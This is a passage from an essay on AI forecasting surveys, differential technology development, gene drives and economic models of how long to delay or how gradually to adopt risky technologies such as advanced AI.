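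Surveying many experts doesn't solve the problem. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would outperform people at all tasks was 2047. In an earlier survey, published in 2018, it was 2061. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) leaves open whether this shift reflects learning or an old habit of placing human-level AI 15 to 25 years away. The paper also warns that answers can depend on how a question is worded, any number mentioned beforehand and who is chosen to respond.

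Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, chose and questioned their respondents much more carefully. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they asked economists, AI company staff, AI policy researchers, members of the public and *superforecasters* (people with proven records in forecasting tournaments) how AI would affect the American economy. They picked research and engineering staff at random from companies behind leading AI models and from well-funded start-ups. They paid experts $100 an hour, and the survey took eight hours on average. They also invited respondents to correct contradictory answers, such as probabilities that did not add up to 100 per cent.

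Only 147 of the 4,866 experts Karger and colleagues contacted finished the survey, about 3 per cent. After checking that respondents belonged to the right groups, they kept 69 economists, 25 policy researchers and 27 people from AI companies. They adjusted the economists' answers to match the people they had invited, but did not adjust those of the smaller groups. The company answers therefore describe those 27 people rather than the industry, and engineers willing to spend a working day on economic forecasts may not be typical.

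For most results the researchers also combined the company staff and the policy researchers into one group of "AI experts". Both the AI experts and the economists expected the economy to grow by about 2.5 per cent a year in the late 2020s. But when asked to assume that AI would surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median economist expected growth of 3.5 per cent a year in the late 2040s, and the median AI expert expected 5.3 per cent. The AI experts also disagreed among themselves about how likely the slowest scenario for AI progress was, with the middle half giving it a probability between 17 and 60 per cent. Across the survey, opinions varied more within each group than between groups.

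### The Forecasting Research Institute's panel

Several of the same researchers work at the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that has run the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) since June 2025. LEAP is due to survey experts about AI every month for three years. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered: 57 people working in industry, 63 computer scientists, 60 economists and 97 people working at policy think tanks. The experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and explained their answers in writing.

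Surveying the same people again makes it possible to tell whether opinions have changed or only the respondents have. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers 264 experts and superforecasters who, in April and May 2026, repeated a forecast they had made about nine months earlier. They rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three quarters stayed within a point of their earlier answer.

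In the same survey, the median expert saw an 80 per cent chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. The definition requires an AI system, in every mainly non-physical occupation, to outperform a professional who is better than 90 per cent of their colleagues. It must do so on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. If this happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because these dates assume that it happens, an expert who held both median views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at only about 40 per cent, half of 80 per cent.

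Nobody can check that forecast soon, but the panel also answers questions about the near future. In one, the experts predicted the length of software task that the best AI model would complete with an 80 per cent success rate by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The figure was an hour and a half when the survey opened, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. More than seven months remained, so the experts had probably guessed too low. If they share a tendency to underestimate progress, surveying more of them won't correct it.

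An early survey of the panel also shows how easily a badly framed question can mislead. The institute asked what percentage of panelists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best description of AI in 2030, but first reported the answers as though they were the probabilities of each outcome. A panelist who was certain that progress would fall on the border between slow and moderate, and so expected the panel to split evenly, would answer 50 per cent for each. A reader would then wrongly conclude that she had no idea which of the two to expect. Comments on the forum version of *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute revised its report after critics explained the mistake.

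### Whether company staff answer differently

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* (2025) reported no systematic differences between the forecasts of the industry, academic and policy experts on its panel. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) found a much clearer divide in 25 long interviews. Researchers at frontier AI companies regularly discussed with colleagues the possibility that AI would speed up its own improvement, and their superiors encouraged them to do so, while the academics were generally sceptical.

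Both findings can be true. The interviews dealt with one narrow subject that people at frontier companies know unusually well, and 25 people are too few to measure how common an opinion is. The company researchers may have been less sceptical because they had seen more capable systems, or because they worked among people who already believed in rapid progress. The interviews cannot distinguish between these explanations, so it makes sense to ask both groups, as the study recommends.

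In the 2023 survey of 50 safety practices, respondents from AGI laboratories agreed with the proposals more on average than those from universities or civil society. Perhaps they understood the dangers better, or perhaps their employers already followed many of the practices. Either way, they were saying what companies should do, which is much easier for an employee than persuading her own company to delay a release.

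An institute cannot learn from any of these surveys what the heads of the companies think. Karger and colleagues sampled researchers and engineers. The Forecasting Research Institute found that its median expert expected considerably less progress than the leaders of frontier AI companies had publicly predicted. Those leaders can see unreleased models that most of the panel cannot, but they also raise money from investors who hope for rapid progress.

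## The argument for steering technology

Rees, who wanted "more and better-directed technology", also told Hebden in 2015 that CSER hoped to help scientists and developers make faster progress. The buzzword, he said, was *responsible innovation*, which means developing a technology with early attention to its effects on society and consulting the people it will affect. Rees did not spell out an argument in that interview, but people who share his view mostly rely on four premises:

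1. The technology will bring large benefits, and some of them will reduce other risks.
2. If one group refuses to develop it, somebody else probably will.
3. People can change the order in which technologies arrive and the form they take.
4. Experts can tell safer directions from more dangerous ones early enough to act on the difference.

If all four are true, trying to stop the technology would sacrifice the benefits and probably fail anyway, while steering it would keep most of the benefits and remove some of the danger. But each premise has to hold for the particular technology in question. Someone who gives each an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the others, should give all four together only 41 per cent. (Steering could still be the right policy for some other reason.)

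### Differential technology development

The central idea is older than CSER. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom argued that nobody could fully enforce a ban on a commercially valuable technology in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance. An imperfect ban is sometimes good enough. For example, the ozone layer can still recover if a few factories keep making chemicals that destroy ozone. But a single self-replicating machine released into the wild might destroy everything, so a ban that stopped 99 out of 100 attempts could still end in extinction.

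Bostrom thought people can influence how fast different technologies develop and perhaps in what sequence. He proposed *differential technological development*: slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, he wanted vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective equipment and sensors to come early, and biological weapons to come as late as possible. If somebody could engineer a certain virus in 2030 but a vaccine would not be ready until 2033, the world would be exposed for three years. Bringing the vaccine forward by two years and delaying the virus by one would close the gap.

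Bostrom is known for his warnings about AI, but he applied the principle to argue that superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) should arrive early. He reasoned that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway. Superintelligence could also help with other dangers, such as advanced nanotechnology, while nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer.

The order in which superintelligence and nanotechnology arrive can matter even if both arrive in the end. Suppose, using invented numbers, that superintelligence has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction and nanotechnology a 20 per cent chance, but that superintelligence, if it comes first, would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 5 per cent. The chance of surviving both is 0.9 × 0.95, or 85.5 per cent, if superintelligence comes first, and 0.8 × 0.9, or 72 per cent, if nanotechnology does. Now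 suppose instead that superintelligence would carry a 30 per cent risk if built soon, and that the extra years gained by developing nanotechnology first would cut this to 10 per cent. The chance of survival is then 66.5 per cent with superintelligence first and still 72 per cent with nanotechnology first, so nanotechnology first is the better order. People who accept the same principle can therefore disagree about which technology should come first if they estimate the risks differently.

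Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, later gave a name to the assumption that most technologies arrive eventually. His *technological completion conjecture* is that, unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will one day obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. If nobody funds the direct route to a capability, somebody may find an indirect one, or general progress may make the direct route so easy that it takes very little effort.

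Bostrom named two ways the conjecture could be false. A possible technology might be too difficult for anyone ever to develop, or people might never develop one that they could have. He also pointed out that having a capability does not mean using it, and that the results may depend on laws, culture, chance and the order in which technologies are developed. So even if the conjecture is true, people would still have plenty to steer.

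For about twenty years these ideas circulated mainly among people who already worried about existential risk. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues wrote *Differential technology development* (2022) to bring them to policymakers and other academics. They worked on the paper at FHI. In a forum post announcing it, Sandbrink and colleagues said they knew of no earlier academic article that set out the principle comprehensively.

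Responsible innovation had until then mostly tried to shape one technology at a time, according to a working-paper version of *Differential technology development*. Someone following that approach might ask how to make a coal power station cleaner. Sandbrink and colleagues consider several technologies together, and would point out that cheap solar panels, a *substitute* for a riskier technology, make the power station less necessary. They also want to advance *defensive* technologies, such as a vaccine against an engineered virus, and *safety* technologies, such as a containment building that makes a nuclear reactor less dangerous.

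The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, 2024), renames the principle and sets two conditions for using it. Someone must be able to anticipate or identify a technology's effects, and someone must be able to change when it arrives relative to other technologies. The paper concludes only that both are sometimes possible, which is much weaker than what a general policy of steering would need. The principle also permits delaying or even halting a technology that increases risk, so steering technology as a whole can include stopping part of it.

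In *My techno-optimism*, Vitalik Buterin (2023) argued for accelerating technology while favouring the kinds that help people defend themselves over the kinds that help them cause harm. Buterin, a programmer and co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, was answering a manifesto in which the investor Marc Andreessen had argued for technology and markets and rejected the fear of progress. Tallinn was among the people who gave Buterin feedback. He called his position d/acc, short for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration" (Buterin, 2025, *d/acc*).

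The word "decentralized" marks a difference from Bostrom, who in 2002 included surveillance among the technologies he saw a strong case for pursuing vigorously, because it helps enforce rules. A network of sensors and cameras that could find a terrorist's laboratory is defensive in that sense, but someone who fears a government that can watch everybody would see it as a threat.

Nielsen (2023) observed in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism* that Buterin's stance was not simply to stop, slow down or go faster. That became clearer in January 2025, when Buterin added two proposals on AI, according to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc: one year later"* (2025). The first would make the users, deployers and developers of AI legally responsible for harm. The second would put a worldwide "soft pause" mechanism in industrial hardware, which could cut available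 computing power by 90 to 99 per cent.

### The levers

Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, a chapter in a book Rees co-edited, thinks that influences such as how scientists train, what their professional bodies expect and who pays them do most to shape technology in practice. People who discuss control over science often overlook these influences and imagine only that scientists do as they like or that an authority decides in advance what they may work on.

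Funding is the simplest way to steer technology. A foundation that wants better air filters for the next pandemic can pay somebody to develop them. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, has promoted a programme for people who want to build the kind of defensive technology Buterin has in mind. Grants also influence scientists who never apply for them, because laboratory heads choose topics partly by what funding is available, and their doctoral students mostly follow. But funding is better at speeding technology up than at slowing it down. Business and the military fund and carry out most research, as Sundaram notes, so a charity that refuses to support a dangerous project may only leave it to a richer sponsor.

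Publication norms affect how quickly a discovery spreads. An editor can ask researchers to leave a dangerous detail out of a paper, and a company can describe what a model does without releasing it. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the main AI conferences, began to require authors to discuss the ethical aspects and future social consequences of their work. This makes them think about harm, but usually after they have finished the research, when its direction is harder to change.

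Standards govern how people do risky work. The biologists who met at Asilomar in 1975 recommended matching containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and developing safer organisms to experiment on, so they changed how research was done as well as postponing some of it. Sundaram also found standards in community laboratories, where people do biology outside universities and companies, though many outsiders had expected none. Many of these laboratories require members to follow a code of ethics. Some interview applicants, or make members work in pairs or groups so that nobody works unobserved. Her evidence comes partly from interviews with members, who, she notes, have a large incentive to appear responsible.

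Liability gives a company a financial reason to prevent harm. If a product has a 1 per cent chance of causing £500 million of damage, the expected damage is £5 million. A safeguard that halves the chance is worth up to £2.5 million to a company that would have to pay for the damage, and much less to one that would not. This incentive weakens for the catastrophes that most concern existential-risk researchers. A company worth £1 billion that causes £100 billion of damage will go bankrupt after paying at most 1 per cent of it. Sundaram applies this point to insurance in the most extreme case, where no insurer can pay out because humanity has gone extinct.

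Price put much of his hope in social pressure within the industry. He told Sergay that the technologists he knew were highly moral people who cared about the wider implications of their work, but that Google, like everybody else, needed some nudging. Social pressure can start before a legislature agrees on anything, and engineers can care about the opinions of engineers in other countries. Regulation would need international agreement, and Price said it was out of political fashion at the time.

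But somebody has to keep the pressure up. Buterin's plan has the same weakness, according to the forum post *Reply to Vitalik on d/acc*. It depends on people continuing to approve of the right sort of builder long after the plan's present supporters have died, and financial incentives often shape what a culture approves of. Suppose a company offers engineers £100,000 a year more than its careful competitors, and most of the profession disapproves of the company. Some engineers will refuse to work there, but the company will hire others, who will then have colleagues who see nothing wrong with the job.

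### Gene drives: a case that fits

The argument for steering works unusually well for *gene drives*, genetic changes that spread through a wild population faster than normal inheritance allows. An animal that carries a gene on one of its two copies of a chromosome normally passes it to half of its offspring. A gene drive copies itself onto the other chromosome in the cells that produce eggs or sperm, so nearly all the offspring inherit it. Scientists hope to use gene drives against the mosquitoes that carry malaria, which kills about 600,000 people a year.

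Let *q* be the proportion of gene copies in the population that carry the drive, and *e* the proportion of copying attempts that succeed. Suppose also that the animals mate at random and that the drive does them no harm. A proportion 2*q*(1 − *q*) of them have one copy with the drive and one without. Copying raises their chance of passing on the drive from 1/2 to (1 + *e*)/2, which adds *eq*(1 − *q*) to its frequency. In the next generation the frequency is therefore

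*q*′ = *q* + *eq*(1 − *q*)

If *e* is 0.9, a drive that starts in 1 per cent of gene copies reaches 99 per cent in ten generations, which for mosquitoes can take less than a year. Reversing the spread would be very hard. A few mosquitoes crossing a border could start the same process in a country that had never agreed to it.

Biologists have also designed gene drives that eventually stop spreading. In a *daisy-chain drive*, they split the machinery into parts on different chromosomes. Part A carries the useful change, such as resistance to the malaria parasite. Part B makes part A copy itself, and part C makes part B copy itself, but nothing makes part C copy itself.

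Suppose that one animal carries a single copy of each part, that every carrier mates with a wild animal, and that each leaves two surviving offspring. If all of the offspring inherit a part, the number of carriers doubles each generation, and if half inherit it, the number stays the same. After *t* generations, on average, one animal carries C, 1 + *t* carry B, and 1 + *t* + *t*(*t* − 1)/2 carry A. After ten generations, 56 animals carry A, which contains the useful change, compared with 1,024 for a self-spreading drive that copies itself perfectly. In practice, carrying C also tends to reduce an animal's number of surviving offspring, so C gradually dies out, after which B and then A stop spreading.

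With gene drives, experts can tell the safer design from the more dangerous one before anybody releases a mosquito, because the difference follows from the rules of inheritance. A funder can pay for the safer design and decline to pay for the other, and the safer one still does much of the same job. But a health programme using it would have to release many more mosquitoes and keep releasing them, so it might reach remote villages late or not at all. If a self-spreading drive would have prevented a tenth of all malaria deaths, a year's delay would result in 60,000 more deaths. An uncontrolled gene drive in mosquitoes would also very probably not be an existential risk, so the example that best fits Bostrom's argument is outside the class of dangers he devised it for.

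### AI safety work that also speeds up AI

Steering is harder in AI, because work that makes a model safer often makes it more useful too. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback* is a good example. People compare a model's answers, and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind developed the method partly for safety, to get AI systems to follow human wishes that nobody can write down as a formula. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of an untrained model more than a hundred times larger. The method then helped make ChatGPT a product that millions of people wanted, and ChatGPT's success attracted a great deal of investment to the industry.

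It is unclear whether this was good steering. Suppose AI will reach a dangerous ability 24 months before an adequate safeguard is ready. A research project brings the safeguard forward by *s* months and the dangerous ability forward by *c* months, which changes the period of exposure by *c* − *s* months. If *s* is 12 and *c* is 4, the exposure falls to 16 months. If *s* is 6 and *c* is 9, it rises to 27 months, even though everybody on the project was doing safety research.

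Nobody knows *s* or *c* for human feedback. Its defenders can argue that *c* was close to zero because companies would soon have found such a profitable method anyway, but then the improvement in safety would also have come anyway, so *s* was small too. The calculation still gives a reason to prefer safety work that does little for the product, such as better security against model theft. Companies have less commercial reason to do this work, so a charity or government that pays for it is more likely to change what happens.

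### Dual use

Technology can also reduce other risks. In his interview with Sergay, Ó hÉigeartaigh gave the examples of technology that could deflect an asteroid and cleaner energy that would limit climate change. He described advances in biotechnology as very dual-use, because they could help cure diseases but also lead to more powerful biological weapons. He thought AI might help both those who attack computer systems and those who defend them, and found it hard to tell which side would gain more.

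Steering towards safer technologies is possible because some defensive technologies are much harder to use for attack than others. An air filter is hard to use as a weapon. Research on how viruses escape vaccines is more worrying, because it could help someone design a virus that does so. In 2002 Bostrom treated developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security, at least unless a responsible country made them first, though they could still be useful against natural dangers. Dual use therefore reduces the number of technologies worth accelerating, perhaps by a lot, but some remain.

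Price pictured many moderately good outcomes for synthetic biology (the design of new organisms or biological parts) and a small chance of very bad ones. For AI, he thought utopia and dystopia were both more likely than anything in between. If he is right, a funder can often separate the useful parts of synthetic biology from the dangerous ones, as with gene drives, but the largest benefits and dangers of AI both come from systems powerful enough to transform the world.

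Buterin is optimistic partly because newer technology helped repair damage that older technology had caused, such as smog, acid rain and the thinning of the ozone layer. People had years to notice and respond to those problems, but an extinction would leave nobody to develop a repair.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described a problem for anyone who wants to control a technology. Early on, developers can change it easily, but nobody knows what its effects will be. Later the effects are clear, but by then companies, customers and governments depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. The argument for steering assumes that people can steer a technology and that experts know where to steer it, but these may not both be true at the same time.

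Price described something like the first half of the dilemma to Sergay. He said that the designers of a self-driving car know they want it to take people safely from A to B, but with AI in general nobody yet knows where B is. Catherine Rhodes, a colleague at CSER, said that slow official reviews make the problem worse in biology. Members of the treaty that bans biological weapons formally review scientific developments every five years, whereas important advances in gene editing had come within a year or two of one another. A five-year cycle could miss most of the period in which changes are easy to make.

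One reply is that some effects are predictable from basic principles. Bostrom recommends what the engineer Eric Drexler calls *theoretical applied science*, which uses computer simulations and established physical laws to study systems that nobody can build yet. The gene-drive equation is a modest example of this approach. The approach is much less helpful for AI, because developers often discover what a model can do only after training it.

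A better reply, at least for AI, is to prefer reversible choices while the effects are still poorly understood. A company can withdraw a dangerous model that it has kept on its own computers, but it cannot recall the copies of one that it has published for anyone to download. To choose between these options, experts need to know only which one they could undo, which is usually far easier than predicting everything the model might do. But a reversible choice helps only if somebody notices the harm in time and is willing to act on it. Scientists should therefore advise policymakers at every stage of development, as Sundaram recommends, instead of once at the beginning.

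It also matters who the experts are. Smith and Lipsitch, who debated the bird flu experiments at CSER, both wanted to prevent a pandemic but drew opposite conclusions about which research was too dangerous. The Asilomar meeting of 1975 brought together about 150 molecular biologists, a few lawyers and one bioethicist, and its agenda left out biological warfare and gene therapy. Stirling (2016) accepts lobbying as a legitimate part of democracy but objects when people with a narrow interest present their case as disinterested science. He sees precaution partly as a way to escape "technocratic capture".

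The remedy in responsible innovation is wider consultation, which would probably have improved the agenda at Asilomar but can also make steering less accurate. The OECD reports that such approaches run into tensions between the decisions that scientific findings seem to justify and those that result from public perception, politics and influential stakeholders. A frightening but fairly safe technology might then face more obstacles than a dangerous one that few people have heard of.

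### Whether somebody will build it anyway

Suppose ten laboratories could each build a dangerous technology, and each has a 30 per cent chance of going ahead, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97 per cent. If one laboratory withdraws, the chance falls only to 96 per cent, so its researchers may reasonably conclude that they would do more good by staying and making their own version safer.

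But laboratories watch one another, and if each goes ahead mainly because it expects the others to, the belief that the technology is inevitable helps to make it so. If that belief weakened and each laboratory's chance of going ahead fell to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one did would drop to 40 per cent. Companies that want to build the technology also have an interest in repeating that it is inevitable.

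The technological completion conjecture does not answer this objection because it does not specify when a capability will arrive. It would hold whether the capability arrived next year or in a thousand years. Because it concerns the very long run, it cannot show that a competitor will build the technology within five years.

Bostrom's 2002 argument about leaky bans is more relevant, but it was mainly about technologies that do not depend on rare materials or large manufacturing plants. Engineered viruses may increasingly fit that description. Frontier AI does not at present, because training a leading model takes huge numbers of specialised chips, which few companies can afford and which are hard to hide. If only two laboratories could build the technology and each had an independent 30 per cent chance of going ahead, the chance that at least one would build it would be 51 per cent, and each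 laboratory's decision would matter a great deal.

Supporters of steering can reply that chips get cheaper and training methods more efficient, so the number of capable laboratories will probably grow, and that companies will not change their plans just because CSER stops believing the technology is inevitable. These points give CSER, which cannot stop anybody, a good reason to focus on the direction of research. They are a much weaker reason for a government that could restrict large data centres, or for a company that is one of the few able to build the technology.

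Bostrom did not think steering would always be enough. If a technology such as advanced nanotechnology threatened to spread before adequate defences existed, he wanted states to limit its uses temporarily, monitor compliance, and use force as a last resort against a country that refused. ChainCatcher's account of the soft pause suggests that Buterin, who began by defending techno-optimism, also wants the option of slowing development.

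## When delay lowers total risk

Slowing down a dangerous technology lowers total risk only if the extra time removes more danger than it adds. Waiting can add danger because other threats continue in the meantime. For example, a nuclear war could end civilisation while engineers are still making AI safer, and a safe, very capable AI might have helped to prevent the war.

People run a *step risk* once, when a technology arrives. A *state risk* builds up for as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition. A hiker who has to cross a flooded river runs a step risk when she crosses, and a state risk from the cold if she waits on the bank for the water to fall. McAleese (2022), in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, takes both terms from Bostrom and treats the first superintelligence as a step risk and asteroid strikes as a state risk.

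### The best delay in a simple model

Let *p* be the step risk if the technology arrived today, *r* the yearly rate at which preparation reduces that risk, and *s* the yearly state risk that the technology would end. If the technology arrives after *t* years, the total risk is about

*p*·exp(−*rt*) + *st*

Adding the two probabilities counts some catastrophes twice, but the error is small when both probabilities are small. Only dangers that the technology would remove belong in *s*. A danger that even a superintelligence could do nothing about is the same whether superintelligence arrives early or late.

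Waiting a little longer reduces the step risk at the rate *rp*·exp(−*rt*) and adds state risk at the rate *s*. The reduction gets smaller every year because less step risk remains, while *s* stays the same. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the two rates are equal, which happens at

*t* = ln(*rp*/*s*)/*r*

If *rp* is no greater than *s*, the best delay is zero, because even the first day of waiting adds at least as much risk as it removes.

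Suppose *p* is 10 per cent, *r* is 10 per cent and *s* is 0.2 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. The first year of delay then removes about 1 percentage point of step risk and adds 0.2 points of state risk. The best delay is ln(5)/0.1, or about 16 years. By then the step risk has fallen to 2 per cent and the accumulated state risk is 3.2 per cent, so the total is about 5 per cent instead of 10. If *r* is only 2 per cent, *rp* equals *s* and the best delay is zero.

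With *p* and *s* unchanged, other values of *r* give these results:

| Yearly rate of reduction (*r*) | Best delay | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | none | 10% |
| 5% | 18 years | 7.7% |
| 10% | 16 years | 5.2% |
| 50% | 6 years | 1.7% |

The best delay is longest when progress is fairly slow. When progress is fast, researchers soon finish most of the work, and when it is very slow, waiting achieves too little to be worth the state risk.

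Some step risk remains even after the best delay. In the main example, people accept a 2 per cent chance of extinction at launch because waiting another year would be more dangerous. Binder (2021) studied a similar trade-off in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* and was surprised at how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

The result also depends heavily on *s*, and 0.2 per cent may be much too high. McAleese used the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for nuclear war, environmental damage, natural pandemics and other natural disasters, which add up to about 0.003 per cent a year. With that figure, the best delay in the main example is 58 years. McAleese also guessed that a year of safety research would cut the risk from superintelligence by about 1 percentage point, roughly 300 times the state risk added by that year.

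But Ord considered other new technologies, such as engineered viruses, far more dangerous than asteroids or nuclear war. McAleese combined Ord's estimates for these into a risk of about 8 per cent this century. Spread evenly over 100 years, that is 0.08 per cent a year, and the best delay is about 25 years. In reality the risk would vary from year to year. If somebody will be able to build a terrible weapon in 2040, delaying superintelligence from 2035 to 2039 adds little risk, but delaying it to 2041 means facing the weapon without superintelligence's help. McAleese therefore favours slowing the other dangerous technologies as well, which is part of differential technology development.

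### Costs that the model leaves out

The formula counts only existential catastrophes, so it leaves out the benefits lost to delay. Suppose a 16-year delay holds up medical treatments that would have saved a million lives a year, resulting in 16 million deaths. Cutting the risk of extinction by 4.8 percentage points would save, on average, about 380 million of the 8 billion people now alive. The delay would still be worthwhile, but much larger medical benefits could reverse that conclusion.

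The formula also assumes that everybody waits. If one company waits and a less careful competitor launches after three years, ignoring all the safety research done in the meantime, the step risk is still 10 per cent and the world has run an extra 0.6 per cent of state risk. The careful company has achieved nothing. (Whether anyone could enforce a pause on all developers is a separate question.)

Delay can also create danger. McAleese worries about a *hardware overhang*, in which computer chips keep getting cheaper while nobody uses them to train more powerful AI. When the delay ends, many small teams can afford to build what only a few large companies could have built before, and they may race one another. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) adds that a pause could push research into military programmes or less cooperative countries, and that a pause called too early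 could discredit a later one. If such effects add 0.3 percentage points of risk for each year of delay, the best delay in the main example falls from 16 years to 7.

*r* also depends on how people use the delay. If a government stops AI companies from training new models and the companies dismiss their safety researchers, the step risk may barely fall.

### Waiting to find out

The formula treats the size of the step risk as known. But a regulator may want to wait because she does not know whether a technology is dangerous and expects to find out. The benefit of keeping a choice open until more information arrives is called *option value*.

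Suppose a technology has a 70 per cent chance of bringing 1 unit of benefit a year for 20 years, and a 30 per cent chance of doing 1.5 units of damage a year over the same period. Nobody can withdraw it once it is in use. Using it immediately is worth 0.7 × 20 − 0.3 × 30 = 5 units on average, which is better than never using it. But if a year of research would reveal whether it is harmful, waiting is worth 0.7 × 19 = 13.3 units on average, because people would use it only if it was good.

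Waiting is better here only because the choice is irreversible and a year of research brings new information. If people could withdraw a harmful technology after a year, using it immediately would be worth 13.55 units, slightly more than waiting. If the research revealed nothing, waiting would be worth 4.75 units, less than the 5 units from using the technology immediately.

Sometimes a technology's harm becomes apparent only when people use it. A complete pause is then useless, but a small trial may be very valuable. If people use the technology at a tenth of its full scale for a year and then either expand it or leave it at that size, the result is worth 0.7 × 19.1 − 0.3 × 3, or about 12.5 units. That is far better than full use from the start or no use at all.

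### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both ways of learning in one model. *Learning by doing* happens when a company expands a technology and sees the results, and *learning by waiting* happens as time passes, whatever the scale. The two can also interact in the model, since some side effects appear only after enough people have used a product for long enough.

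In one model, a company decides in each period how far to scale up a technology that is either good or bad for society, and it cannot reverse any scaling up. The company is more willing to gamble than society is, because it bears only part of the harm or keeps an outsized share of the gains. It may also know more than the regulator. The regulator can tax or restrict the company but does not know what the company will learn, so she looks for the policy that does best in the worst case.

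Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an *adaptive speed limit* is such a policy. In each period, the regulator caps the technology at the scale she would choose if she ran it herself with the information she has. Below the cap, the company can do as it likes and pays nothing. The regulator raises the cap as reassuring evidence comes in. If the evidence is worrying, she leaves the cap where it is, which amounts to a pause.

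Suppose the cap lets an AI company expand from one million users to ten million. If the company expands to ten million, that is what the regulator would have chosen herself. If it stops at one million, perhaps because its private tests went badly, it has declined a risk that it is more willing to take than society is. Anything that deters the company should also deter society, so the regulator benefits from the company's knowledge without seeing the tests. No policy can guarantee more, because the company might know nothing that the regulator does not.

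Some other policies, including certain taxes, offer the same guarantee at the start. But the regulator would later have a reason to change them, and a company that expects this may adjust its behaviour to influence the change. If the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that offers the guarantee and that the regulator would always be willing to keep.

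The result depends on the company being more willing to take risks than society is. A company that holds back a useful medical model for fear of lawsuits is more cautious than society, and a speed limit would not make it release the model sooner. The regulator must also be able to measure the scale of the technology and enforce the cap. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limit should be, who should decide it and how to monitor it.

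They mostly set aside the preparation that the delay formula depends on, but they show how to include it. When they assume that a bad technology can become good over time and that harms are harder to fix at a larger scale, an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy. Writing in June 2026, they judged that a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on large AI experiments had been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. This is weak evidence about the original decision, because a risk can be a bad one to take even if no harm follows.

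### Adopting a technology gradually

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The model includes learning by waiting but not learning by doing. In their main example, there is a 20 per cent chance that the new technology will prove disastrous. If it does, the disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the sectors using the technology cannot switch back. For instance, schools that rely on chatbots might be unable to give them up even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

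Each year without a disaster lowers the chance of one. After 20 such years, the 20 per cent chance has fallen to about 8 per cent. It is therefore best for the sectors with the least potential for harm to adopt the technology first and for the others to follow as confidence grows. If the old technology improves by 2 per cent a year, full adoption should take about 40 years when the new one improves by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 when it improves by 3.8 per cent.

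Acemoglu and Lensman reach the surprising result that a better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that they assume the damage grows with the technology's abilities. For example, a model that writes better also produces more convincing disinformation. Another reason is that faster growth puts more of the total benefit in the distant future, so a short delay matters less. If the damage in a sector is smaller than what the technology produces there, faster improvement should instead speed up adoption.

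In this model, unregulated companies adopt the technology too fast because they do not pay for all the damage it causes. A separate tax for each sector could correct this. If that is impractical, a government can still help by keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen far enough.

The case for patience assumes that society learns equally fast however few people use the technology. This is plausible for a weakness that researchers can find in a laboratory, but much less so for an effect on elections or schools. Acemoglu and Lensman acknowledge that early adoption might teach people more, which could justify experiments in a few sectors. Gans (2024) also studied how fast to adopt AI when its harms are uncertain. According to Economic Policy's summary of his argument, *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, the reason to pause is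 to learn during the pause, and without such learning the only option is to push forward unless people are "really worried".

These models also fit recoverable disasters better than existential ones. In them, half of the sectors can return to the old technology after a disaster, which would be impossible after extinction.

### Growth and the value of life

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in exchange for getting richer. In his simplest model, using advanced AI for a year raises everyone's consumption by 10 per cent but brings a 1 per cent chance of extinction, though Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up". People can stop using the AI at any point and keep the wealth.

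Jones starts from the value Americans place on a year of life, which is about $250,000, or roughly six times their average yearly consumption. A 1 per cent chance of losing everything is therefore as bad as losing 6 per cent of consumption. The AI adds 10 per cent to consumption, so using it is worthwhile. But as people get richer, extra money matters less to them and survival is worth more. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption.

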